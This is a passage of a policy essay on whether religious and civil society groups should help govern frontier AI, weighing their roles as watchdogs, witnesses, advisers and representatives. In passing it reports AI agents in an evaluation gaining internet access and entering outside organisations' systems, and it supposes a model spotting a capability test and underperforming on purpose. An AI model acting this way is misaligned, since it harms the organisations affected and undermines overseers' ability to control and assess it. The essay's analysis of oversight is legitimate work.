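# Faith and civil society groups in frontier AI governance: whether they should take part, and how their involvement has been organised

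## Who governs frontier AI, and what taking part can mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A few firms, nearly all in the United States or China, train these models. Those firms, some governments and a small circle of technical specialists make most of the decisions about how to test the models, who gets access to them and when to stop. Religious communities, charities, rights groups and similar bodies have asked to take part in those decisions. They say they hold developers to account and often see harm to particular communities first. Some critics reply that people without technical training cannot judge the risks. Others suspect that companies consult outsiders mainly to look as if they had listened. Much of the disagreement depends on the facts about who makes each decision and how much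 say an outsider could have in it.

What counts as "frontier" AI changes as the technology advances. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "advanced AI", which they define as systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones of the day, including specialised systems. Lawmakers need measurable criteria, and American bills usually start from the amount of computation used to train a model and often add a cost or revenue threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

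### Who holds the decision

Companies decide most of what happens to a model before the public sees it. Each leading developer has a safety framework, a document that lists the severe harms its models might cause and sets out how the company will test for and guard against them. The company writes this document, applies it and can change it. In August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the "critical" thresholds described in the old text. There were good reasons to revise the text, most of which dated from 2023, but OpenAI was changing its own rules just as they began to constrain it.

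In the United States, Congress could pass laws that bind AI developers but has not yet done so. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found that several bills were circulating in early December, with no agreement on which of their core ideas might pass. The heads of six technology firms had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The executive branch has more leverage than this voluntary approach suggests. CSIS notes that five developers have agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models before release, and on 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to block non-citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

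State legislatures and governors have gone further than Congress. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish a safety framework, and Illinois has approved a bill that also requires outside evaluation. Governors can also block bills, as California's Gavin Newsom did in 2024 when he vetoed a much stricter one. The White House has tried to override state AI laws, but so far only through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

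The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the EU AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models under it. The Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The American frontier bills that CSIS compared define a catastrophe by more than 50 or 100 deaths, or by more than a billion dollars of damage, whereas the European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A harm to one minority community could be serious but fall far below the American thresholds, so faith and civil society groups that know about such harms can contribute more under the European law.

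The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The host government runs each summit, and the governments and companies present decide what they will sign. Velasco and colleagues consider the series' heavy dependence on each host's skill and effort a weakness. The summits have produced declarations and voluntary pledges. Twenty-eight governments signed the first declaration, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament.

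The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, pointed out in UN News' *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that every government had an equal seat there, while the most important companies are based in two countries. A separate scientific panel of 40 members advises governments, according to Gokmen's *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay* (2026). Neither body can give orders to developers, so national governments decide what follows from the two bodies' work.

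In the second half of 2026, OpenAI decided on its own authority when to stop training its latest models, whether its repairs were sufficient and when to start again. By its own account, its models gained internet access and entered third-party systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company paused training in late September, the second such halt in three months, saying it would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards were in place. It resumed on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that by then OpenAI had tightened its security, barred internet access and, after a wider review, informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a September poll cited by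 AP, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

### Who is asking for a part

A civil society organisation is a non-profit body independent of government and business, such as a rights group, a charity, a union or a research institute. The term covers technical experts as well as lay people. For example, METR and Redwood Research are non-profits that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Critics who say that civil society cannot judge technical risk probably do not mean organisations like these.

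A faith or belief group is a religious community, one of its institutions, or an organised non-religious body such as a humanist association. Humanists are included because of British equality law. Section 10 of the *Equality Act 2010* protects "religion or belief", including the lack of either, and defines belief as any religious or philosophical belief. The official notes to the Act link this breadth to the freedom of thought, conscience and religion in Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They give humanism and atheism as examples of beliefs, and support for a football team as something that would not qualify. Among other criteria, a philosophical belief must concern a weighty aspect of human life and have a certain cogency and seriousness.

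In law, "belief" includes religious beliefs such as Christian doctrine. Among British charities and public bodies, however, it usually means non-religious belief, as the British Humanist Association's *Beliefs, non-religious worldviews, and Humanism* explains. The Inter Faith Network describes the usage in the same way and also gives humanism as its example. So "faith or belief" has come to mean, roughly, the religions and the humanists. The groups brought the Act's vocabulary with them, but the Act protects people from discrimination and gives no organisation a right to a hearing on AI policy.

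In 2023, the founders of the AI Faith and Civil Society Commission, a British-based coalition, wrote to the UK technology secretary in the week of the Bletchley summit. Their letter uses the phrase "faith or belief" throughout and lists Humanists alongside Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews, Muslims and Sikhs. One signatory was from Humanists UK. In 2026 that organisation, acting under its own name, sent the digital economy minister a humanist declaration on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Humanists UK urges government to adopt human-centred AI principles*.

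Faith and civil society groups often take part through a multi-stakeholder process, in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society all contribute to a decision or a text. The term describes who takes part, but not whether anyone besides the organiser can change the result.

### Degrees of participation

Most writers on what taking part can mean still go back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor American neighbourhoods, and had watched officials hold meeting after meeting without giving anything up. She defined citizen participation as "a categorical term for citizen power" and arranged what she had seen on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how far citizens could determine the outcome.

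The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation, in which officials try to win over or "cure" the people they have invited. Arnstein calls the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism. People hear and speak, and under placation a few get seats on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain real power at partnership, where they can bargain, and gain more through delegated power and citizen control. Four degrees are enough for most purposes: being informed, being consulted (which includes placation, since the organiser still decides), sharing a decision, and controlling it.

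Publishing safety frameworks is one way to inform people. The California and New York laws let anyone read how a developer says it will manage catastrophic risk, though the developer can black out sensitive parts. OpenAI's notices to organisations affected by its agents are another example. Arnstein thought that informing people could be the most important first step towards real participation, but she complained that the information often came late and went one way, with no channel for a reply.

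The UN Dialogue is an example of consultation. It received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. If later UN texts follow the governments' order of priorities, the other submissions probably had little influence.

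No public example is known of a faith or civil society group sharing a decision about a frontier model on terms that the developer could not change alone. The closest case is that of METR and Redwood, which had access to OpenAI's internal systems and published what they found. But OpenAI itself declared the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards patched, and The Straits Times reports that the two evaluators had not verified the fixes. Arnstein's standard for partnership was higher. In her Philadelphia example, a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the Model Cities policy committee, money to hire its own planners, and the right to negotiate over every plan before it went to the city council. The residents won these terms by threatening to mobilise against the city's funding application.

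There is also no example of outsiders controlling a decision, at least among the groups covered here. This fits the wider pattern described in *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), which applies the ladder to AI in general and places users at informing or consultation at best. The paper also uses an existing term, "participation-washing", for the abuse of the lower rungs, in which an organiser presents a process as participatory when the participants cannot affect its outcome.

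Arnstein herself listed several limits of the ladder. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and in real life there might be 150 rungs. For frontier AI, a more important limit is that the ladder measures only power, so readers may assume that a higher rung is always better. Mushkani and colleagues, who want far more public control, concede that technical oversight or legal accountability may restrict participation where the stakes are high. How much power a group should have depends on what it is there to do. A federation of churches with a veto over the design of a bioweapons test would have more power than it could use well, but it would have too little if it had no say over how a chatbot counsels its grieving members.

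### Four roles

In their 2023 letter, members of the AI Faith and Civil Society Commission describe their organisations as "critical watchdogs", as often the first to identify harms to specific communities, and as able to represent the public's concerns. They also ask for ethical guidelines built on shared values. They acknowledge that faith and civil society leaders "may not be experts on AI". Whether this weakens their case for involvement depends on which of these roles they are filling.

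A watchdog monitors developers or officials and publicises or contests their failures, and it can do so without being invited. It needs documents, incident reports and people who can interpret them, usually lawyers, investigators or engineers, and sometimes it needs a court. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil liberties group, has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws, and that the non-profit Tech Oversight Project has urged the new Congress to call technology chiefs to hearings. A watchdog must also be independent. Google hosted the meeting that produced the Commission's letter, which proves nothing about the letter's contents but raises a question about the independence of a body that means to monitor companies like Google.

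A group acting as an early witness of harm reports what is happening to people it knows. For this it needs local knowledge and access to someone who can act on the report. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who were sure that poor residents, overcharged by neighbourhood shops, needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and both sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents did not have to learn town planning, and they were only consulted, which suggests that a low rung on Arnstein's ladder can be enough for a witness if the organiser is willing to listen.

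A developer asks moral advisers what it ought to want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic drew on religious and ethics leaders for the "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both met religious groups at a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. It also reported that advocates of AI regulation and safety were sceptical. An adviser needs training in ethical argument or a religious tradition, and has to see a draft while the company can still change it. This work often depends on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with a watchdog's duty to publish. One organisation can attempt both roles, but the developer will be unsure what it can safely share, and the public will wonder what the organisation is withholding.

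A representative of affected people needs a mandate from them, not technical or moral expertise. Those people must have chosen the representative, or at least be able to correct and replace them. Representatives also have the strongest claim to a share in the decision itself, because they stand in for those who will bear the result. Arnstein distrusted boards on which officials had placed a few hand-picked "worthy" poor who answered to no one in the neighbourhood. Faith and belief bodies face a similar problem. In 2017 the British Humanist Association had around 55,000 members and supporters. In polls it had commissioned, 6% of British adults chose "humanist" as the word that best described them, and 22% held views that matched the humanist outlook. The association could speak for its members and supporters with some confidence, but it had much less authority to speak for the 22%, most of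 whom had never joined it.

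## The case for including them: watchdogs and early witnesses of harm

The 2023 letter announcing the AI Faith and Civil Society Commission came out of a meeting of 30 leaders of religious, humanist and civil society organisations in the week before the Bletchley summit. Google hosted the meeting, and Sajid Javid, a former British home secretary, chaired it. The signatories asked Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, to ensure that the summit gave their concerns "due consideration". The letter, published by the Christian think tank Theos, contains brief versions of most of the arguments for including such groups.

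### The letter and the Commission

The case depends on the signatories' claims that their organisations are "critical watchdogs" and are "often the first to identify harms" to particular communities. They gave no example of either. They acknowledged that they "may not be experts on AI", though at least one of them, Adrian Weller, was an expert, as head of safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research.

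The letter ends with six requests, none of them for a vote. The signatories wanted governments to use international human rights law to hold developers to account, to spread the ownership and benefits of AI beyond a few firms, and to base ethical guidelines on values shared across faiths, beliefs and sectors. They asked for more attention to current harms, such as surveillance, biased algorithms and automated welfare decisions, which they thought were overlooked in favour of longer-term dangers. They also asked decision-makers to engage with a wider range of people, especially disabled people, and to help civil society and faith communities learn more about AI.

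The nineteen signatories included a director of the children's charity Barnardo's, a rabbi who is also a barrister, the chairman of a Sikh organisation and three people from the digital theology centre at one college. According to Humanists UK's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer and patron of Humanists UK, co-wrote the text. Her involvement may be why human rights law comes first in the list of requests.

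The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which promotes interfaith relations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life supported the October meeting. The signatories did not disclose any sums or say what Google had provided beyond hosting. The Forum launched the Commission in London that December with help from a British consultancy, the Good Faith Partnership, as Shehadi reported in *Faith initiative backed by Abu Dhabi peace forum*. Senior people from both organisations had signed the letter. One director at the consultancy runs the work of both the Commission and the Forum's British arm, according to a speaker's biography from the Bradford Literature Festival.

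The same circle had already met in June 2023, when more than 40 faith leaders, officials, academics and technologists held a conference in the Palace of Westminster. The Forum's British arm worked with the Faraday Institute in Cambridge to turn the conference into a handbook, *AI, Ethics & Faith* (2024). The conference concentrated on Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but by October the organisers had also brought in Buddhists, Hindus, Humanists and Sikhs. The Commission therefore seems to have begun as the project of a fairly small network of interfaith organisers, who then widened it. There is nothing improper in that, and most coalitions probably start this way, but it gives the Commission a better claim to convene communities than to represent them.

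At the launch, the organisers promised that over the next year the Commission would present findings to the British and Emirati governments and hold meetings in Mauritania, the Vatican and Silicon Valley. One of its main backers came from a country whose government was to receive the findings. Saqib Bhatti, a junior British technology minister, responded that the government would take a "collaborative" approach to AI.

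Most of the Commission's publicly visible work since then has been events. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) includes one, held with the Abu Dhabi Forum in 2024, in a long list of religious activity on AI. On 2 December 2024 the Commission was the partner for an evidence session in the House of Lords, held by an informal group of MPs and peers interested in AI. The record, APPG AI's *AI and Our Spiritual and Cultural Lives* (2025), lists as witnesses the Bishop of Oxford and Silkie Carlo, a commissioner who also directs the privacy group Big Brother Watch. The Commission still existed in June 2026, and Humanists UK's *Humanists helping to shape global AI regulations* (2026) describes how the charity recommended its format to the European Parliament as a model for regular dialogue. There is little public trace of the findings promised for 2024, though the Commission may have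 delivered them privately.

### Critics outside the incentives

The case for a watchdog depends on why AI developers cannot watch themselves. The signatories of 2023 pointed to the risk that "short-term commercial and economic interests" would outweigh social and ethical concerns. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same argument at greater length in May 2026, at the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. These include the need to stay commercially viable and keep up with the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and the pride and ambition of the people involved.

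Olah argued that good intentions do not remove the effect of these pressures, because sincere people also reason under them. Some people outside the companies do not feel these pressures, so he said that if AI is to go well, they have to pay close attention and be willing to tell the companies when they are failing. He also said that people who think computer scientists like him should handle these matters "are mistaken", because AI raises questions that are larger than his field in both their nature and their consequences.

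Olah's statement carries some weight because he is a founder who has seen the pressures at work, and admitting to them does his company no obvious credit. But the speech committed Anthropic to nothing. Olah asked for "informed critics" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", without offering them a part in any decision. On Arnstein's ladder of participation, he was inviting people to be consulted or to criticise from outside, and they could already criticise without an invitation.

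The argument is weakest where it treats these groups as outsiders. Religious and civil society bodies have funders, reputations and institutional interests, some of which are tied to the AI industry or to people with strong views about it. Google, for example, hosted the 2023 meeting. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supports a programme that prepares material on AI for American churches and mosques, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*. Pope Leo gives a much older example in the encyclical. Apologising for the Church's part in slavery, he concedes in a note that "Political and, at times, even economic needs overcame the demands of the Gospel."

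A weaker form of the argument survives this, and it is probably the one to defend. A critic only needs to be free of the developer's incentives. A union wants to protect jobs and a church wants to keep its members, and each will make mistakes as a result, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a company hurrying to release a model before a competitor does. Several critics with different biases will miss less than one developer alone. A body that takes money from developers therefore loses much of its value as a critic, however wise its members are.

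This argument applies as much to a privacy group, a university department, a newspaper or a regulator as to a diocese. But a large religious body may also be harder to wear down than a small charity that relies on a short-term grant. The Catholic Church, for example, does not need a technology company's grant to survive, and the organisers of a Council on Foreign Relations webinar, *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, introduced it as one of the world's most significant civil society institutions.

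### Closeness to the people harmed

The claim that faith and civil society groups are early witnesses depends on their hearing about harms before companies do. Some harms fall mainly on one group and do not show up in an average across all users. The people affected may tell a priest, a caseworker or a helpline before they tell a company, if they tell the company at all. Someone in the organisation then has to notice that several people have the same problem, trace it to an AI system, and reach a person who can do something about it.

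Nick Chatrath, a writer on AI who spoke at the Westminster conference, gave the religious version of the argument in the Faraday Institute's handbook, where he observes that every social movement brings winners and losers, and that "at best, people of faith look out for losers". Secular organisations made the same claim in more detail at the Commission's launch. Kate Devlin, speaking for Humanists UK, pointed to the workers in developing countries who moderate content for AI companies for low pay, and to mining in places with very poor protection of human rights. Maria Harb of Stop the Traffik, an anti-trafficking charity, drew on the charity's own work to describe both how AI and targeted advertisements can reach women at risk and the privacy problems that this creates.

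A group qualifies for this role through its contact with affected people. Religious and secular organisations can both have that contact, but many of each do not. A policy institute in Westminster, Christian or otherwise, may have no more contact with a content moderator in Nairobi than Google does. Faith groups do have unusual reach, since they meet their members every week and hear about troubles that people would not put in a complaint form. The American programme for churches and mosques relies on this reach. In its first year it focuses on evangelical churches in Southern California and on mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, where large congregations live close to the technology companies.

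Tracing the harm to an AI system is the difficult part. The signatories of the 2023 letter themselves wrote that civil society lacks AI literacy, "especially among faith or belief communities", and asked for help with it. People who do not know that a model was involved cannot report it. A family that loses a benefit sees a refusal letter, and the adviser who helps them appeal may see only an unusual run of refusals. Such people are the first to feel the harm, but it may take an investigator or an engineer to identify the cause. The argument also needs evidence of how often these groups notice harm first, which the signatories did not supply.

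The argument is also harder to apply to frontier AI, because most of the present harms on the signatories' list, such as biased decisions about welfare and the use of AI in surveillance, can come from fairly narrow systems that have little to do with the most capable general-purpose models. A group's long experience with a welfare algorithm shows that it can document harm from software, but not that it will see the next harm from a frontier model early. Devlin's examples support the argument better, because companies rely on moderators and miners to build these models, and these workers can suffer before anyone outside has used the product.

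In 2023 the Commission's founders treated concern about existential risk as a distraction from present harm. Shehadi reports that they worried large technology companies would steer the conversation towards existential risk while "racing ahead". That contrast is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026. The intrusion was a present harm from frontier models and also the kind of event that people worried about long-term control had warned of.

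### A say for those who bear the result

A person can have a claim to influence a decision without special knowledge of it. Most people accept, for example, that residents should have a say in whether the council puts a road through their neighbourhood, because they will live beside it. The same argument applies to frontier AI only if developers' decisions have large effects on people who did not choose them, voting and buying do not give those people enough influence over a handful of companies, and an organisation can represent their views faithfully.

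The first is easy to grant. As for the second, no American federal law yet binds the developers, so a voter in Ohio has little influence over them, and a voter in Kenya has less. Faith and civil society groups have trouble with the third.

The Faraday Institute's handbook treats religious people as a population that AI policy leaves out. It cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which call for the inclusion of underrepresented populations, and it quotes Javid's remark that about 85% "of us profess some faith". That figure is roughly right for the world but too high for England and Wales, where 37% of people reported no religion in the 2021 census. It also works against the argument, because if 85% of people are religious, they already make up most voters, customers and politicians. The case is much stronger for small faiths, whose members may be too few to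 matter to a legislator or to show up in a company's user statistics.

The 2023 signatories also appealed to law, citing article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and article 15 of the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which both concern a share in scientific progress and its benefits. These articles directly support the request that AI should not enrich only a few firms, but give rather less support to a request for a part in governing it.

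Some of the people AI will affect have not been born, so they cannot speak for themselves. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the long-term effect of AI on future generations as a particular concern of religious leaders. Institutions that have lasted for centuries may well think further ahead than a company that reports results every quarter. But future people cannot appoint or dismiss representatives, so no organisation has a better mandate from them than any other.

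The right to a say belongs to individuals, and a church can claim it only on behalf of its members, as a union or a tenants' association can. If people were heard mainly through organisations, a Catholic nurse who belongs to a union would be heard twice and a freelance translator with no affiliations would not be heard at all. This is a reason to prefer elected bodies where they are available, and to use organisations to cover what those bodies miss. Humanists UK appears to lean the same way, since it made democratic oversight one of its central demands when it wrote to the British government in June 2026, according to Digital Watch.

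Pope Leo XIV treats participation as a duty. He signed his encyclical, a formal teaching letter, on 15 May 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, which the new encyclical recalls in paragraph 3. The Pope says technology is never neutral. He describes a choice between building Babel, his image for remote and prideful power, and rebuilding Jerusalem, his image for a community centred on human beings. The second image comes from the biblical story of Nehemiah, in which priests, goldsmiths, merchants and ordinary households each repair a stretch of the city wall.

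He comes closest to saying who should act in paragraph 213, in a section headed "We can all do our part". He explains each person's responsibility with a line from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*: "It is not our part to master all the tides of the world". Our task, in the rest of the passage, is to uproot the evil in the fields that we know, for the sake of those who come after. The passage gives this task to everyone, including people without technical training, but it limits them to acting on what they know and can reach, and gives them no claim to direct the whole. A parish that warns its members about a fraudulent chatbot would be doing its part, and so would a Catholic engineer who objects to a weapons contract.

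In the same month, Pope Leo also approved a commission of seven Vatican departments to share information about AI projects, including policies on the Holy See's own use of AI. Any school, hospital or charity can set such policies too. A religious body that runs thousands of these institutions is also a large customer, and can set conditions before it buys AI products.

### Traditions of moral reasoning

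Olah told the Vatican audience that the machinery behind AI models is the work of mathematics, programming and science. Companies grow a model from an enormous body of human writing rather than designing it part by part, as engineers design an aeroplane, and the result is a little like a fictional character. He thinks the choice of character, and how it should deal with the world, are questions more for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large. He said he wanted the Church's help with three questions: what the rich countries that build AI will owe the global poor if it displaces labour on a large scale, what a flourishing life would look like when AI is widespread, and what kind of thing the models are.

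If he is right that such choices are moral ones, people trained in moral reasoning have something to contribute to them. The argument also assumes that religious traditions have thought for a long time about relevant questions, that developers can put their conclusions to use, and that people outside the tradition can accept the reasons. *Faith and AI*, a research project at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues that a discussion that leaves out religious communities ignores centuries of ethical thought and a central part of many people's moral outlook.

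This argument does distinguish faith or belief groups from civil society in general. Barnardo's knows a great deal about children at risk, but it has no developed doctrine about the nature of persons. The argument is not exclusively religious, though, because humanists and academic philosophers can make the same claim.

Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, the president of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, gives a Muslim version in the Faraday Institute's handbook. He explains that Islamic law exists to protect five things: religion, life, reason, property, and human integrity, which includes the family and individual dignity. AI without a robust ethical framework could threaten all of them. This list covers more harms than the American frontier bills, which count deaths and financial losses. On this view, a chatbot that left its users less able to think for themselves would harm reason, even if nobody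 died or lost money. Bin Bayyah also wants AI ethics to rest on innate values that all people share, with rights for "both the believer and the atheist".

That universal ambition makes the proposals easier for outsiders to accept, but it creates a problem for the handbook, which elsewhere recommends faith voices because they are unique. If everyone already shares the values, it is harder to say what a developer would lose by asking only secular ethicists. Perhaps the best reply is that people who share a value can still differ in how often they think about it and what practices they have built around it.

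Rabbi Harris Bor, who signed the 2023 letter, gives an example of such a practice based on Shabbat, the weekly Jewish day of rest, which recalls God's rest after the creation and the freeing of the Hebrew slaves. He argues that people will need "a time or space where AI doesn't go", so that they can get some distance and see where they are heading. Readers can see the point without believing either biblical story. A company that earns more when people use its product more is unlikely to suggest such a break, whereas Bor has a moral tradition to draw on and no such commercial incentive.

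The humanist case for inclusion does not rely on revelation. At the Commission's launch, Devlin called AI "incredibly technocratic" and said that the global south and many other parts of society were missing from the discussion. She makes this criticism with technical knowledge of the field, as an AI professor with a doctorate in computer science, according to Humanists UK's *AI and society panel, with Professor Kate Devlin*. In June 2026 her organisation welcomed the Pope's concerns in *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* and added that humanists had set out their own framework, the Luxembourg Declaration, a year earlier. Humanists and the Pope reach similar positions on human dignity despite incompatible beliefs about its source, which is useful to a government that wants principles people of different beliefs can accept.

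On other questions the traditions will not agree, even internally. Ramon Harvey, a scholar of Islam, told the Westminster conference that some Muslims would deny on principle that a machine could have a soul, while another reading holds that every living thing has a soul, which leaves open whether there could be artificial life. This bears on Olah's question about what the models are. A company that consults five theologians about it may get five careful answers. Moral advisers can improve the company's reasons for choosing one of them, but the company still decides.

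Advisers also need to understand what they are advising on. The handbook's contributors worry about "the default utilitarian approach of machine learning systems", which seems to be a confusion. Developers train models by optimising a numerical score, but utilitarianism is a theory about maximising welfare, and a score can just as well reward a model for keeping promises or refusing to lie. Choosing what to reward is a moral decision, as the contributors suspected, and they would have more influence over it if they described the training process correctly.

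### From reporting a harm to deciding a release

Bor told Shehadi that the Commission wanted to bring faith voices "to the table". This could mean an address for complaints, a hearing, or a vote on whether a company releases a model. Neither the 2023 signatories nor Olah asked for a vote. It is still worth working out whether closeness to harm would justify one, because people can easily shift between these meanings of "the table".

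Witnesses should have a right to report harm because they know something the developer does not, listening to them takes little effort, and the developer can check a report before acting on it. For the right to have any effect, the developer must also have a duty to receive reports and answer them. Witnesses do not need to understand how the model works, just as a tenant who smells gas should be able to reach an engineer at any hour without having to show qualifications.

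But witnessing harm from earlier models does not qualify someone to certify a new one. Before a release, a company has to judge what the new model can do, whether its safeguards will hold, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A witness knows how earlier models affected particular people. This knowledge is sometimes highly relevant to the decision, for instance if an earlier model encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves and the new one was trained similarly. At other times it doesn't help. In the incidents that led OpenAI to halt training in 2026, the people closest to the harm were security staff at the organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered, and religious leaders knew of it no earlier than anyone else.

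The number of groups is also a problem. The 2023 meeting included seven religious and belief traditions, but a frontier model reaches far more communities, divided by language, disability, work and place as well as by faith. If closeness to some harm earned a group a seat, thousands would qualify, and with only a few seats, somebody would have to choose among them on grounds other than closeness.

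Supporters of a seat might argue that companies ignore reports from people who have no power over them, and Arnstein's account of American city officials makes this believable. A seat would be one remedy. Others would be a legal duty to reply within a fixed time and a right to take an unanswered report to a regulator, both of which would work for groups too small ever to win a seat. Supporters might also argue that deciding what risk is acceptable is a value judgement, which the company should not make alone. That is a serious argument, but it rests on the right of affected people to a say. Everyone the model affects has that right, including those who have noticed no harm, so whoever sits in the seat needs a mandate from them.

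When a decision falls almost entirely on one community, its closeness to the harm supports giving it a share in the decision as well as a role in reporting problems. One example is deciding how a chatbot should answer a Sikh user's questions about scripture. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, which manages Sikh temples in northern India, recently held a consultation about problems with AI content on the faith, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum. Its scholars probably know more about Sikh scripture than any developer, and Sikhs bear most of the consequences of a bad answer, so a developer could reasonably share such decisions with them.

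Even there, a shared decision needs limits, because communities have internal disagreements in which their leaders take sides. A religious authority that controlled a model's answers about its religion could use that control to hide abuse or to remove the views of dissenters and former members. Those people are also close to harm, which sometimes comes from the leaders. A developer that wants early warning from a community has to let members contact it directly as well as through their official representatives.

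A seat would also change the group that accepted it. If a charity voted to release a model and later investigated that model, it would be investigating its own decision. The charity might decide that the influence was worth the loss of independence, but it could not then rely on the argument for outside critics that Olah made at the Vatican.

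## The case for leaving technical risk to specialists

Before a company releases a frontier model, somebody has to judge what the model can do, how it can fail and how likely each failure is. Critics of wider participation argue that very few people can judge these technical risks, and that religious leaders and charities would only add delay and confusion. The critics are right about part of the release decision, but people disagree about how large that part is.

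### What an outsider would have to judge

Suppose a company tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model does badly. The model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have detected the test and underperformed. Finding out which requires reading the transcripts, trying other prompts, perhaps examining the model's internal workings, and knowing enough biology to recognise a nearly correct answer. Someone also has to judge whether the safeguards would withstand people who spend weeks trying to get round them. Most people with these skills work for developers, government institutes or a few non-profits, and a bishop who read the full test report would probably have to take its conclusion on trust.

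Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted the companies to set "reasonable boundaries" themselves, and Futurism quotes him as adding that nobody in government "could get it right". He was arguing against government regulation, but his reasoning would also exclude churches and charities.

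As Schmidt stated it, the claim is too strong. The non-profit evaluators METR and Redwood Research are counterexamples. Schmidt himself took a broader view later that month, when he warned of an "existential risk" from AI and called what to do about it "a broader question for society", according to Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023). At a later Axios event he still thought the technology was advancing faster than governments could understand it, but MeriTalk reports that he now supported global bodies modelled on the UN's climate panel and its nuclear agency. The defensible version of his argument leaves technical risk to specialists, whoever employs them.

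Lay people may also fear the wrong things, because a vivid danger is easier to imagine than a likely one. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts on risk put it twentieth. But the League's members also estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They seem to have included dread and the possibility of a catastrophe in what they meant by "risk", so only part of their disagreement with the experts was about facts.

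The same difficulty arises with religious leaders' comments on AI. Peter Prove, an official of the World Council of Churches, wrote in May 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) should have been developed in the equivalent of "a level 4 biohazard facility", according to Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups*. An engineer could not tell from this comparison which network connections to cut. Yet OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment later that year, so Prove was worried about a real problem, even if he could not have said how likely it was.

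*Advances in Art* (2026), which proposes using art to teach people how AI works, warns that non-technical citizens may be "confidently misinformed", fluent in the vocabulary without understanding the technology. It offers no data for this. It blames influencers and AI companies' marketing, which is a reason to doubt that briefings from developers would correct the problem.

Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, accused the Pope of "tech editorializing" after the encyclical came out, according to Futurism's *The Pope Just Low Key Declared Holy War on Artificial Intelligence*. Others made the more substantial criticism that the Pope should have said more about technology. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) complains that he dealt at length with familiar problems such as biased algorithms and water use, but never discussed artificial general intelligence or the catastrophic risks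 that leading scientists attach to it. The same article notes that an earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova*, discussed both in January 2025. The Church evidently had access to the relevant knowledge, yet its most prominent statement gave little help to anyone trying to judge those risks.

### Delay, secrecy and cost

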